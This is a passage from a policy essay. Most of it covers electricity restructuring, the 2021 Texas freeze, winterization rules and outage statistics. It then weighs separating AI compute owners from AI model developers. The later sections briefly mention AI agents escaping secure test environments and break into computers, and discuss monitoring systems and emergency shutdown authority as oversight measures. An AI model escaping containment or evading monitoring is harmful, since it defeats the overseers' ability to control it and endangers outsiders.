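These results depend on several assumptions. Gruber and colleagues assumed that gas plants had fixed their fuel price beforehand, although gas became extremely expensive during the freeze. Raising the discount rate from 5% to 10% reduced the gas capacity worth winterizing from 15,000 megawatts to 7,000. Some old plants would also have closed before the next freeze. But leaving out the 2021 freeze, which owners could not have known about, lowered the capacity worth winterizing only to 13,000 megawatts.

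As in PJM, companies with many plants also gained from a shortage, but Gruber and colleagues think this was a lesser reason in Texas, where no small group of companies dominates the market.

### The insurance that nobody bought

On average, then, the high price gave plant owners a good reason to winterize. Mays argues that the main problem was risk. In his view, Texas had "missing markets" rather than missing money, because owners could not turn the possibility of high prices in a future freeze into income they could rely on when paying for the work.

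The two-firm example from the beginning can show why. Protecting a 1,000-megawatt plant costs $450 million, or $29 million a year over 30 years at 5%. A severe freeze comes once every eight years and lasts 66 hours, about the average in the simulations. A merchant owner sells the plant's output at the market price. An integrated firm uses an identical plant to serve its own customers, who pay a fixed $100 per megawatt-hour. If the plant freezes, the firm must buy replacement power at $9,000 per megawatt-hour. The table gives the yearly result in millions of dollars, leaving out fuel costs and ordinary profits.

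| | Plant protected, year with a freeze | Plant protected, other years | Plant unprotected, year with a freeze | Plant unprotected, other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant owner | +565 | −29 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated firm | −29 | −29 | −587 | 0 |

Protecting the plant is worth about $45 million a year on average to either firm. The high price makes the separated owner's gain (b1 in the earlier notation) as large as the integrated firm's total gain (b1 + b2). If both firms are risk-neutral, there are no longer any investments that only an integrated firm would make.

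If the firms do mind risk, separation can weaken the incentive to winterize even when the price is high enough. Winterizing insures an integrated firm against a loss that could bankrupt it. A merchant generator has no such loss to insure against, so for it winterizing is only a gamble that loses money in seven years out of eight.

A contract could fix this. Suppose a retailer that serves the same customers pays the merchant $50 million a year for the right to buy the plant's output at $100 per megawatt-hour. The merchant now earns $21 million a year after paying for the protection. If it leaves the plant unprotected and the plant fails in a freeze, it has to buy power at $9,000 per megawatt-hour to meet the contract. The retailer pays $50 million a year to avoid losses that average $73 million a year but come all at once.

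Mays, Craig and colleagues argue that two mild assumptions are enough to explain why markets like ERCOT's invest too little in withstanding rare events. The assumptions are that investors dislike risk and that firms cannot trade all of their risks with one another. Mays and colleagues suggest requiring retailers to sign contracts and compensating customers for power they don't receive. Shu and Mays (2022) add in *Beyond capacity* that an efficient market would offer many kinds of contract to suit different attitudes to risk.

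Such contracts are scarce partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose the retailer in the example has only $20 million. In a freeze it loses that amount and goes bankrupt, and others bear the rest of its $587 million loss. Its own losses then average only $2.5 million a year, so it would not pay $50 million to avoid them.

According to Energy Innovation's *Lessons from the Texas Big Freeze*, the costs of the freeze pushed many retailers, municipal utilities and cooperatives to bankruptcy. Bond Case Briefs' *Ercot Still Short $1.3 Billion in Energy Payments* (2021) reports that at the end of February 2021 ERCOT was still $1.3 billion short of what it owed generators, because other companies in the market had not paid. So even a plant that had run through the whole freeze could not be sure of collecting what it had earned.

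As in other restructured markets, a careful retailer in Texas could not protect its own customers from the blackouts, because utilities cut power neighborhood by neighborhood, regardless of retailer, as *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur, 2023) explains.

Contracts would still not have covered most of the public's losses. Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) used a survey to estimate that a one-hour outage in ERCOT costs about $35,000 per megawatt-hour. At that value, a protected 1,000-megawatt plant would save customers $2.3 billion in a 66-hour freeze, almost four times what its owner would earn at the price cap. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the 2021 blackouts actually cost about $87,000 per megawatt-hour. An integrated firm would not have counted these losses either, unless its regulator required it to.

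The freeze therefore supports a limited criticism of separation, which probably made some owners more reluctant to spend money that would have paid off on average. But the neighboring utilities, which did not have this problem and could ask regulators to let them recover the cost from customers, still lost about a third of their conventional plants. Both groups had received the same advice, and neither was required to follow it.

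Economists disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the market. Peter Cramton wrote in Utility Dive that the lesson was "markets need to work better", and critics replied there that ERCOT had failed just as it had in 2011. Lo Prete and Blumsack think the main causes were poor planning and poor understanding of how gas and electricity depend on each other. They also think markets alone are unlikely to prepare a grid for rare disasters, so the state may do better to require winterization than to leave it to each owner.

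### Mandatory winterization

Texas made winter protection compulsory within months of the freeze. Governor Greg Abbott told the legislature to treat the matter as an emergency, and ERCOT's chief executive called the proposal "a good idea", according to the Texas Tribune. Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June 2021, required the Public Utility Commission to set minimum standards for power plants and to penalize owners who don't meet them.

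The law was less strict with the gas industry. It called for a map of the facilities that power plants depend on and winterization rules for the critical ones. Canary Media summarized the early result as winterizing power plants but not gas supply systems. If only the sites on the critical list have to winterize, a gas company has a reason to stay off the list, and utilities may then cut its power in the next freeze. Since a lack of gas caused more than a quarter of the incidents in 2021, rules for power plants alone cannot solve the problem. Gruber and colleagues also found that gas system failures were the largest cause of shortages in their simulations.

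In August 2021 FERC approved standards requiring power plants across the country, including those in Texas, to have a cold-weather plan from April 2023. FERC and NERC's investigators recommended that owners also identify the parts that could freeze, protect them, and correct the cause after any freeze-related outage. They recommended requiring new and existing plants to be able to run at temperatures based on records of extreme weather, and giving owners a chance to recover the cost. NERC turned much of this into a separate standard, EOP-012.

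These standards don't cover gas wells, so the investigators asked Congress, state legislatures and the gas industry's regulators to require similar protection for them. Such rules suit power plants, as tree rules suit long-distance lines, because failures are too rare for penalties afterward to be enough.

The commission also lowered Texas's price cap from $9,000 to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, partly to get plants to start earlier when supplies are tight. In the two-firm example, this cuts the average yearly reward for protecting the plant from $74 million to $41 million. That still exceeds the $29 million cost, but protecting the 14th 1,000 megawatts would earn only half as much, about $20 million. The lower cap protects retailers from ruinous bills, but it makes the winterization rules more important because the price alone would now support much less of the work.

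Some reformers wanted to require retailers to contract for reliable plants in advance. According to Mays, consultants estimated that one version would cost $460 million a year. They expected it to prevent outages worth $62 million if lost electricity was valued at $5,000 per megawatt-hour, or $620 million at $50,000. At the $35,000 in Brattle Group's later survey, the benefit would be about $434 million, just below the cost. But the consultants used the same kind of model that had missed the 2021 freeze, so the true benefit may be larger. In 2023 lawmakers chose a variant of a capacity market, according to the Cato Institute's *Texas Electricity Two Step*.

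The Texas grid has performed better in later freezes. Borenstein and colleagues list Tennessee and North Carolina, but not Texas, among the places with shortages in 2022, the year of Winter Storm Elliott. ERCOT now buys power and reserves together in real time, a change that Mays had recommended. This new system passed a test during Storm Fern, in the winter of 2025–26, according to a summary that appears alongside Energy Risk's *Report urges boosting Ercot price cap, restructuring Texas power market*.

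This is encouraging but does not show how much the winterization rules contributed. Both storms may have been milder in Texas than the one in 2021, and a market reform can work well in a freeze that puts little strain on the plants. Demand is also rising. The Cannon Online's *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1* describes a model of the Texas grid in 2030 in which a one-in-ten-year winter storm causes more than 40 hours of outages. Even with only typical breakdowns at gas, coal and nuclear plants, customers would go without more than 200,000 megawatt-hours, about a fifth of what they lost in 2021. Winterization can keep existing plants running, but Texas could still run short of power on a windless winter night if it has too few plants.

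## Other causes of worsening reliability, and how much can be put down to separation

The Texas grid failed because too few power plants were running, but most of the time Americans spend without power is due to storm damage to local lines. The average customer lost power for 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the yearly average of the previous decade, according to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Hurricanes and other major events caused 80% of those hours. Interruptions outside major events usually total about two hours a year.

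Longer outages since the plant sales of around 2000 are not enough to show that the sales caused them, because reliability has also worsened in Colorado, which never restructured. The state's largest utility, Xcel Energy, still owns power plants there. HPPR's *Xcel outages are on the rise in Colorado, regulators say* (2026) reports that its customers lost power for an average of 95 minutes a year from 2015 to 2023 and 89 minutes in the first half of 2026 alone. State staff attributed the increase mainly to more frequent interruptions rather than major storms. In Pennsylvania, which did restructure, large outages have also become more frequent over the long term, according to Times Leader's *PUC reports fewer major outages in Pa. in 2025*, though weather caused 52 of the 55 in 2025.

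### What makes outages longer

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, have produced three national studies of outages since 2012. Joseph Eto and colleagues wrote the first. *Assessing Changes in the Reliability of the U.S. Electric Power System* (Larsen, LaCommare and colleagues, 2015) extended it, and *Severe Weather, Utility Spending, and the Long-term Reliability* (Larsen, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) extended it again.

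| Study | Utilities | Years | Trend in minutes lost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 155 | 2000–2009 | Up about 2% a year |
| 2015 | 195 | 2000–2012 | Up nearly 10% a year with major events, just over 1% without |
| 2020 | 203 | 2000–2015 | No significant trend |

An increase of 10% a year would triple outage time in 12 years, but the increase disappeared when the researchers added three years of data and a few more utilities and used a different weighting. The 2020 study also found that the number of interruptions fell by 1.8% a year. Whether outages became longer depends on the period and on how a study treats storms, and that has to be settled before asking whether separation made them longer.

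The 2015 study is the most detailed on causes. It related each utility's yearly outage figures, including major events, to its weather and its network:

| Difference | Minutes lost | Number of interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wind 5% above the utility's average | +56% | +14% |
| Wind 10% above average | +75% | +15% |
| Rain and snow 10% above average | +10% | No clear effect |
| Lightning strikes up 10% | No clear effect | +2% |
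| Hot weather 10% above average | −8% | No clear effect |
| Share of lines underground up 10% | −14% | No clear effect |

Customers in the sample lost power for an average of 372 minutes a year, so a year 5% windier than usual would add more than three hours. The result for heat is less certain, since the 2020 study found more interruptions in unusually hot years. Density matters too, as a utility with 10% more customers per mile of line had 4% fewer interruptions when major events are left out.

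Weather still affects reliability figures that leave out major events. In those figures, a year with 5% more wind had 5% more minutes lost, but a year with 10% more wind had 2% fewer. Larsen and colleagues think this is because the windiest storms counted as major events and were left out. A utility can therefore report fewer minutes lost in a year when its customers actually lost more.

Better weather data helped only somewhat. The 2020 study counted days with gusts above 40 miles per hour, heavy rain and similar extremes, and these explained 16% of the variation in the number of interruptions and 7% in minutes lost. The rest could include an effect of separation, but it also includes the effects of ice and tree cover, which the researchers could not measure. None of the three studies tested whether selling its plants affected a utility's reliability.

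Such data are easy to misread, as the findings on spending show. The 2015 study found no link between a utility's spending in one year and its outages in the next. The 2020 study found that an extra $1,000 per mile of local line was associated with 3 to 5% more minutes without power in the same year. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the outages caused the spending, because utilities have to repair storm damage. The same $1,000 spread over the previous three years was associated with about 1% fewer minutes without power.

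That last figure gives a rough idea of how much the extra investment by utilities that sold their plants might have improved reliability. Suppose a utility with 30,000 miles of local line spent an extra $30 million a year, about what Cicala found. That is $3,000 per mile over three years. If the link is causal, customers would lose power for 2 to 3% fewer minutes, or around ten fewer minutes a year, a change small enough that one windy year would hide it.

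### Better counting looks like worse service

An outage management system automatically records which customers have lost power and for how long, information that utility staff previously pieced together by hand. Eto and colleagues found that reported reliability fell after a utility installed or upgraded such a system, and they thought the cause was more accurate records rather than worse service.

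Suppose a fallen tree branch cuts power to 800 customers at 2 a.m. and a crew restores it at 4 a.m. The first customer phones at 2:40, and the clerk guesses that the fault affects 600 customers. The paper record shows 600 × 80 = 48,000 customer-minutes. An automated system that detects the fault at once records 800 × 120 = 96,000. The recorded outage time doubles even though the outage is the same.

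By the 2020 study, 85% of the utilities had these systems, up from 65% in the first study. The researchers could not separate the effect of the systems from the passage of time, because both advanced together. Their model showed no trend in minutes lost when it included the years since installation, but a fall of about 4% a year when it left that variable out.

Automated outage recording could easily distort a study of separation. Utilities that sold their plants invested more in their wires businesses, and if some of that money went into automated recording, their recorded outages would have risen even if actual outages had not. The bias could run the other way in some places. Only 49% of the New England utilities in the 2020 study reported having an automated system, compared with 95% in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, although most utilities in both regions had sold their plants.

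### A few blackouts dominate the record

Ordinary outages are weak evidence of whether restructuring made the grid more likely to collapse, as it did in 2003. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, examined the blackouts that companies reported to NERC from 1984 to 2006, which caused only about 4% of all customer interruptions. The median number of blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers was 11.5 a year before 1998 and 23.5 afterward.

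The doubling closely fits the dates of restructuring, since California's market opened in 1998. But much of it came from the smaller events on the list, which companies may have become more likely to report. Hines and his co-authors adjusted for growth in demand, kept only blackouts of at least 300 megawatts and removed natural disasters such as hurricanes. They concluded that the evidence did not show large blackouts becoming more frequent, but did show that they had not become rarer despite better technology.

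Most of 1998 is missing from the records, and Hines and colleagues later noted that their list of the largest blackouts omits that year's great ice storm because NERC's data gave no size for it. Few researchers have been able to extend the series. Lecture notes from Texas A&M (2025) still use the figures up to 2006 and call them dated, partly because researchers' access to information has changed.

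Even with perfect records, changes in reliability would be hard to attribute to separation, because rare, large blackouts account for much of the risk. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) finds that in the western grid, a blackout ten times as large is only about ten times as rare. If costs rise in proportion to size, the few blackouts between 10,000 and 100,000 megawatts do about as much total damage as the many between 1,000 and 10,000. The paper estimates that blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry roughly three to twelve times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000, depending on how costs grow with size.

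The West had about five blackouts a year above 100 megawatts. They averaged 1,500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 4,500. If researchers compared the ten years before a reform with the ten years after, they would have 50 blackouts in each period, and the standard error of the difference in average size would be

4,500 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 900 megawatts

The average would have to more than double, rising by about 1,800 megawatts, before the change stood out from chance. That estimate is optimistic, because the usual rule of two standard errors works badly when a few events are so large. Counting blackouts works a little better, but there were about 12 a decade above 1,000 megawatts, so the number would still have to change by about 80% to stand out.

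The timing of one blackout can determine whether restructuring appears to have made blackouts worse. The largest western blackout in the data, 30,390 megawatts in August 1996, accounts for nearly a fifth of all the power lost in the region's blackouts over 22 years. It happened two years before California's market opened. Had it happened in August 1999, restructuring would seem to have made blackouts far worse. Comparing the two largest blackouts in the Northeast doesn't settle the question either. The 1965 blackout, before restructuring, affected about 15% of the US population, and the 2003 blackout, after it, affected about 17%.

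### Who restructured, and what came with it

The regional results in the 2020 study look bad for restructuring at first. Interruptions fell by 4.4% a year in the Mountain states and by 3.2% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Mississippi and Alabama, where utilities mostly kept their plants. They fell by only 0.7% a year in New England, did not change measurably in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and rose by 0.9% a year in Texas and three neighboring states.

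But those data begin in 2000, when many of the sales were already complete, so they include almost nothing from before the sales. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania also started with fewer interruptions than most of the country, so they had less room to improve. Texas shares its region with Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana, which kept integrated utilities. Current interruption rates look better for restructuring. In 2024, customers in Maryland, Illinois and Massachusetts, all restructured, averaged less than one interruption, according to EIA. Maine restructured and Vermont did not, and both have frequent outages because trees fall on the lines.

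The states that restructured had high prices, often because of expensive nuclear plants and old supply contracts. Those prices may have been unrelated to how well their wires worked, but these states also tended to be older, denser and more coastal than the others, and each of those features affects outages.

The reforms also came in bundles. Many states froze retail prices, ordered or encouraged plant sales, joined an independent operator's market and adopted outage standards within a few years. An invented case shows what this does to a comparison. One utility sells its plants, and its recorded outages rise from 120 minutes a year to 150. A neighbor that keeps its plants goes from 120 to 130. A researcher who knows only the date of the sale would report that separation added 20 minutes:

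| Cause of the 20-minute gap | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Price freeze that discouraged maintenance | +8 |
| New automated system that records more | +10 |
| Fines for missing an outage target | −5 |
| Worse storms | +4 |
| The sale itself | +3 |

A neighboring integrated utility may not be a clean comparison either, because integrated utilities trade in the same wholesale markets as merchant owners and, in PJM, face the same shortages. Comparing the two groups can show the effect of selling plants, but not the market's effect on both.

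Fuel prices and demand are the main complications in judging how separation affects spare capacity. Cheap gas pushed down power prices after 2008. A merchant reactor that needs $40 per megawatt-hour to stay open will close if the price stays at $30, while an integrated utility can keep an identical one running at its customers' expense. The closure is an effect of separation that appears only when gas is cheap, so a study of the years before 2008 would have missed it.

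How reliable a grid looks depends partly on how fast demand is growing. In the 2020 study, sales per customer rose only from 25.1 to 27.1 megawatt-hours between 2000 and 2015, about 0.5% a year. With so little growth, hardly any grid needed many new plants, so a structure that was poor at building them would have looked fine. Once data centers arrived, even a good structure would have struggled. A study that stopped in 2015 would therefore probably find separation harmless, while one that started in 2024 would probably blame it for worsening reliability.

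### What a convincing test would need

A better study would combine Cicala's method with the Berkeley data on weather. It would need each utility's outage records from the early 1990s onward, with one definition of an interruption and with major storms reported both in and out. It would also need the dates of each plant sale, price freeze, outage standard and new recording system, and a set of similar nearby utilities that kept their plants. The equation might be

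ln(SAIDI) = utility + year + β × sold + γ × storms + δ × recording system + θ × price freeze + error

The utility term removes lasting differences between companies, and the year term removes anything that affected all of them. β is the effect of the sale.

Such a test could detect fairly small effects. In the preferred model of the 2015 study, the unexplained variation in the logarithm of SAIDI was 0.26 without major events and 0.73 with them. With Cicala's 44 divested utilities, his other 79, and five years of data on each side of the sale, the standard error of β without major events would be about

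0.26 × √(2/(44 × 5) + 2/(79 × 5)) ≈ 0.03

A change of about 6% in ordinary outages would then be clear, or nearly 20% with storms included. The real thresholds would be higher, because a utility's bad years tend to come together. Again, the obstacle is that the early records are missing.

A later separation avoids that obstacle. Exelon's utilities in Illinois, Pennsylvania, Maryland and nearby states separated from their sister company's power plants in 2022, when regulators already had years of outage data and most utilities had automated systems. The plants had been selling power at market prices for two decades, so the split ended common ownership and changed little else. But it involved only one parent company, so a few bad storms in its utilities' territory could determine the result.

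### Grading the evidence

The grades below measure only how well each kind of evidence isolates the effect of splitting companies. A low grade doesn't mean the work is careless.

| Evidence | What gets in the way | How well it isolates separation |
|---|---|---|
| Output of nuclear reactors after sale | New owners also faced market prices and often ran more reactors | Fairly well |
| Investment in wires after plant sales | States chose to restructure, and spending is not reliability | Fairly well, for spending only |
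| Costs of wires businesses after plant sales | Few forced sales, and changes in accounting | Partly |
| Withheld supply in California | The price freeze and the limits on contracts came with the sales | Partly |
| Investigations of single failures | They can identify a missing safeguard but not how often integrated firms omit it | Partly |
| Texas and its integrated neighbors in 2021 | Different weather and access to imports | Poorly |
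| Comparisons between countries | Few countries and inconsistent outage data | Poorly |
| PJM's capacity shortfalls | Data centers, late auctions and a price cap | Poorly |
| Counts and sizes of large blackouts | A handful of events decide the answer | Hardly at all |
| National and regional outage trends | Storms, better recording and no data from before the sales | Hardly at all |

Even the reactor studies can't fully distinguish the effect of the split from the effect of losing guaranteed income. Diablo Canyon also improved under PG&E, which suggests that the change in income rules accounts for much of the improvement.

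Very little of the time that customers now spend without power is due to separation. Most of it comes from storms hitting lines that the reforms left with their old owners. Separation could have contributed more to generation shortages, but the evidence on those comes mostly from the lower half of the table, so an estimate of its share in the Texas blackout or PJM's shortfall would be a guess.

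## Separating AI compute from AI models: where the electricity comparison holds and where it fails

The evidence from electricity restructuring is clearest on reactor output and spending on wires, and much less clear on shortages and blackouts. How much of it applies to AI depends on how similar the two industries are. The AI proposals would separate ownership of the compute layer, the firms that own and rent out AI chips and data centers, from ownership of the model layer, the firms that train and release AI models.

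Compute is like a power plant because it produces an input that someone else turns into a service. It is also like the wires, because rival firms have to share it. Most people who want to separate compute from model development have the comparison to wires in mind.

### Who owns what in late 2026

Google is an integrated company that designs AI chips, rents them out through its cloud business and trains the Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips and sell access to their own models, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend on these three companies for much of their computing.

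The cloud companies also own parts of the developers. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Their shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6%, though it has agreed not to convert them while it owns more than 12%.

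The commercial ties may matter more than the shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. That averages more than $27 billion a year until 2033. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, which keep a fee. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls Amazon, Google and Microsoft "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

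OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft is a long-standing partner, and Amazon has finished investing $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Corden (2026) reports in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that an analysis of Microsoft's filings suggests around 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

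People disagree about how concentrated the compute layer is. Ramzanali (2025), in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, gives Amazon 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, and thinks this calls for regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, calls the concentration moderate. It uses an index that adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares and puts cloud computing at 1,410, below the 1,800 at which American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. Ramzanali's three shares give the same number:

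29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410

The figure therefore seems to leave out smaller providers, though including them would probably add little to it. The same paper gives about 490 for the organizations that produce frontier models. But the index treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated competitors, although Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and rents it chips.

### Who wants to separate them

An early version of the idea appeared in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), which suggested breaking up AI companies by function as a last resort. Its examples were the breakup of AT&T's American telephone monopoly and the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial banks from investment banks.

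Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made the fuller case for separating cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it, so that a cloud company has no products of its own to favor. Their main precedent is a 1906 law that barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. They also argue that separation is easier to enforce than a rule requiring equal treatment. A regulator can see whether a company owns a forbidden business, but has to investigate to learn whether it gave a rival slower service.

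They accept that a cloud company without its own models could still choose its customers or charge some of them more, so they would add rules on equal access. If designing chips and running data centers work better together, they would let one company do both but not develop models. Google could then keep its chips and cloud business but would have to give up Gemini.

Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) combines separation with rules that would make it easier to change providers and require cloud companies to identify their customers. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes requiring the dominant companies to sell their cloud businesses, which a dedicated regulator would then audit and stress-test.

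Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed such a separation in the National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on 1 October 2026. Every AI company would need a federal charter modeled partly on those of national banks, according to her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026). A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would also be illegal for infrastructure and systems companies to hold stakes in each other, share directors or make exclusive deals, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains. Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, said in December that the company's cloud business would have to choose between the two, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split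 Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026).

The ban on stakes would go further than the split, presumably forcing Amazon and Google to sell Anthropic shares worth about $308 billion at the listing price. But the framework is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the limits would apply to particular corporate structures.

All these plans assume that a cloud company gains by favoring its own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of one company that sells access to an AI model while competing with its customers, finds that this motive weakens when customers can switch suppliers cheaply. But switching clouds can be expensive. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator points out that moving data into a cloud is free, while moving it out can cost thousands of dollars. If exit fees are the main obstacle to switching, banning them might achieve much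 of what separation would, at far less cost.

### Electricity as a model, but rarely as a test

Several of these writers use electricity as an example of an industry that governments regulate. Narechania and Sitaraman want computing capacity to be open to all kinds of uses, "like electricity", and Ramzanali calls the cloud an essential utility. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* he relies more on railroads and the coal they carried. Few people seem to have asked what happened to reliability when governments split up the electricity industry, which is a more useful question for anyone proposing to split up another industry.

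The electricity reformers also tried equal-access rules, in Order 888, before most utilities sold their plants. Those rules proved hard to police, even though American electricity regulators had dispatch records and published tariffs to check. Narechania and Sitaraman expect such rules to be hard to police in AI too, where cloud contracts are mostly private.

### Safety duties for compute providers

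Another argument about compute concerns safety, because training the most capable models takes so many chips that a few companies can see it happening. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) estimates that training compute had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, which makes it impractical for most developers to own the hardware they need. Under its scheme, providers would identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, much as banks identify their depositors.

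Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that compute providers should be legally required to secure their data centers, keep records of large-scale use, check what customers were doing, and act against those who broke the rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI already required companies to declare the location and power of their large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, Ramzanali still listed know-your-customer checks among the things Congress should require.

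Such duties depend on who owns the provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* observes that many leading developers either build their own data centers, as Google does, or have close financial ties to their providers. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted rules to keep developers and providers independent enough of each other. This argument for separation has nothing to do with prices, and its parallel in electricity is the independent system operator.

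Any American scheme would also have limited reach. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models counted for 2025 in the supply-chain paper, and American organizations released 68. A duty on American cloud companies would not cover models trained in Chinese data centers, regardless of who owns the American data centers.

### Who gets hurt

When a branch falls on a local line, the utility's own customers lose power. Similarly, when an AI service goes down, its paying customers can't use it, and they will leave if it fails too often.

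Safety failures are different because they can harm people who never bought anything from the developer or the cloud company, as when a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists the dangers that Senator Maria Cantwell wants federal standards to address, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and AI agents that escape from secure testing environments. Nearly all the harm from these dangers would fall on outsiders.

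The comparison therefore holds only for rare, severe failures that hurt mostly outsiders, such as the 2003 blackout and the Texas freeze. Neither integrated nor separate firms had enough reason of their own to prevent those failures, and the same is probably true of AI.

### Nothing to count like outage minutes

Britain's payments per minute of lost supply could work for AI downtime too. Safety has no comparable unit, because a stolen model, a successful cyberattack and an agent that got out of its test environment can't be added together. Outsiders also often learn about such incidents only if the company reports them.

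Rarity makes this worse. Suppose developers report four serious incidents a year, and a new rule halves the true number. Over four years before and four years after, the expected totals are 16 and 8. The standard error of the difference is

√(16 + 8) ≈ 4.9

so a drop of 8 would be only 1.6 standard errors, too little to distinguish clearly from chance. In the meantime the number of AI systems in use would have grown and companies would have become better at detecting incidents. Utilities that installed automatic outage recording seemed to become less reliable for the same reason, and a developer that watches its models closely may look worse than one that doesn't.

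On this point, the comparison with local outages fails, so the British solution does not carry over to AI. Rules for preventing rare failures, such as those on tree clearance under long-distance lines, are a better guide. An inspector can measure the gap between a tree and a wire before anything goes wrong. Checking whether a monitoring system would catch a misbehaving AI model is harder, but a regulator could stage a harmless version of the misbehavior and see whether the system detects it.

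### No guaranteed income to lose

The American plant sales split ownership and also ended the plants' right to recover their costs from customers. Much of what followed, good and bad, seems to come from losing that right.

No AI company has such a right. Google can pay for safety work out of its other profits, but no regulator guarantees that it will get the money back. Separating compute from models would therefore remove only common ownership, so the American plant sales are a poor guide to whether it would help or harm. Exelon's 2022 split, which changed little besides ownership, is a closer precedent, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on reliability yet.

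But a ban on stakes would also cut off a source of funding for developers. Amazon and Google have put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic, including Google's purchase of shares at the listing. Under a ban, developers would have to raise money from investors who don't also sell them chips. That may be easy for Anthropic, which can now sell shares to the public, but it would be harder for a smaller company, which might save money by cutting safety research.

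Utility-style regulation could give compute companies a guaranteed return, which they don't have now. If a regulator set cloud prices to cover costs plus a return on capital, these companies would have the same reason to build too much that utilities had before restructuring. They would also have a reason to agree to expensive security measures, provided these counted as capital.

### Seconds on the grid, hours in a data center

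The owners of power plants and wires depend on an operator to coordinate them minute by minute. In Texas in 2021, the operator had only nine minutes to prevent a grid collapse.

Training a model needs very tight coordination among chips, but one company runs all the chips in the cluster. The data center's owner and the model's developer don't have to balance anything between them second by second. If a machine fails during a run that saves its progress every hour, the developer restarts from the last saved copy and loses at most an hour's work. The failure doesn't spread to other companies' data centers because no shared frequency connects them.

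The electricity comparison fails most clearly on coordination, and this difference favors separation. One of the strongest arguments for the integrated utility was that plants and lines are hard to coordinate, and most of that argument doesn't apply to AI.

After separation, developers would still need to secure computing years in advance, as electricity retailers need to secure power plants. Unlike California's utilities, Anthropic has signed long-term contracts, one of them for ten years. Its prospectus still warns that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of Anthropic's competitors in which they have invested. Separation would leave a provider with no models of its own to favor, but it could still favor developers in which it had invested.

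The other is an emergency stop. An agent that is breaking into other computers has to be shut down quickly, and the company that owns the chips can do that without understanding the model. Jayapal's framework would require every AI company to have a shutdown system that federal inspectors could trigger. In 2003 MISO could see parts of Ohio's grid but lacked clear authority to give orders there. If different companies own the chips and the model, the contract or the law has to specify in advance who may shut the model down, and what happens if the compute provider does it by mistake.

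### What each side can see

In Texas, utilities cut power to gas sites that they didn't know were critical. Cloud providers and AI developers have a similar information gap. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data leaves the data center, but it usually doesn't know what the customer is training. The developer knows that, but can't see who else has access to the data center or how well the provider guards it.

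Companies could exchange more of this information, but at present they have a good reason not to. Anthropic's prospectus says that cloud companies could learn things from its operations that would help them compete with it, and that selling through their marketplaces already shows them its prices. A developer is unlikely to tell Google what its next model can do if Google is about to release a rival. Separation would remove that reason for secrecy. Splitting up electric utilities mostly had the opposite effect, because it spread information once held in one control room across several companies.

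The electricity comparison holds as a warning about gaps in information, which separation might narrow in AI but would not close. A developer may want to keep its methods from a provider that rents chips to its competitors, and a provider may prefer not to know about a customer's dangerous experiment. Both sides would need a short list of things they must report, such as very large training runs and suspected break-ins. Anything too sensitive to share with each other would go to a government body or an auditor.

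### When care pays

Cloud companies and developers lose revenue when their services stop, just as the owner of a merchant reactor does when it shuts down, and business customers will probably avoid a model that leaks their data. The comparison holds for preventing outages and leaks, and integrated and separate firms should both do this well.

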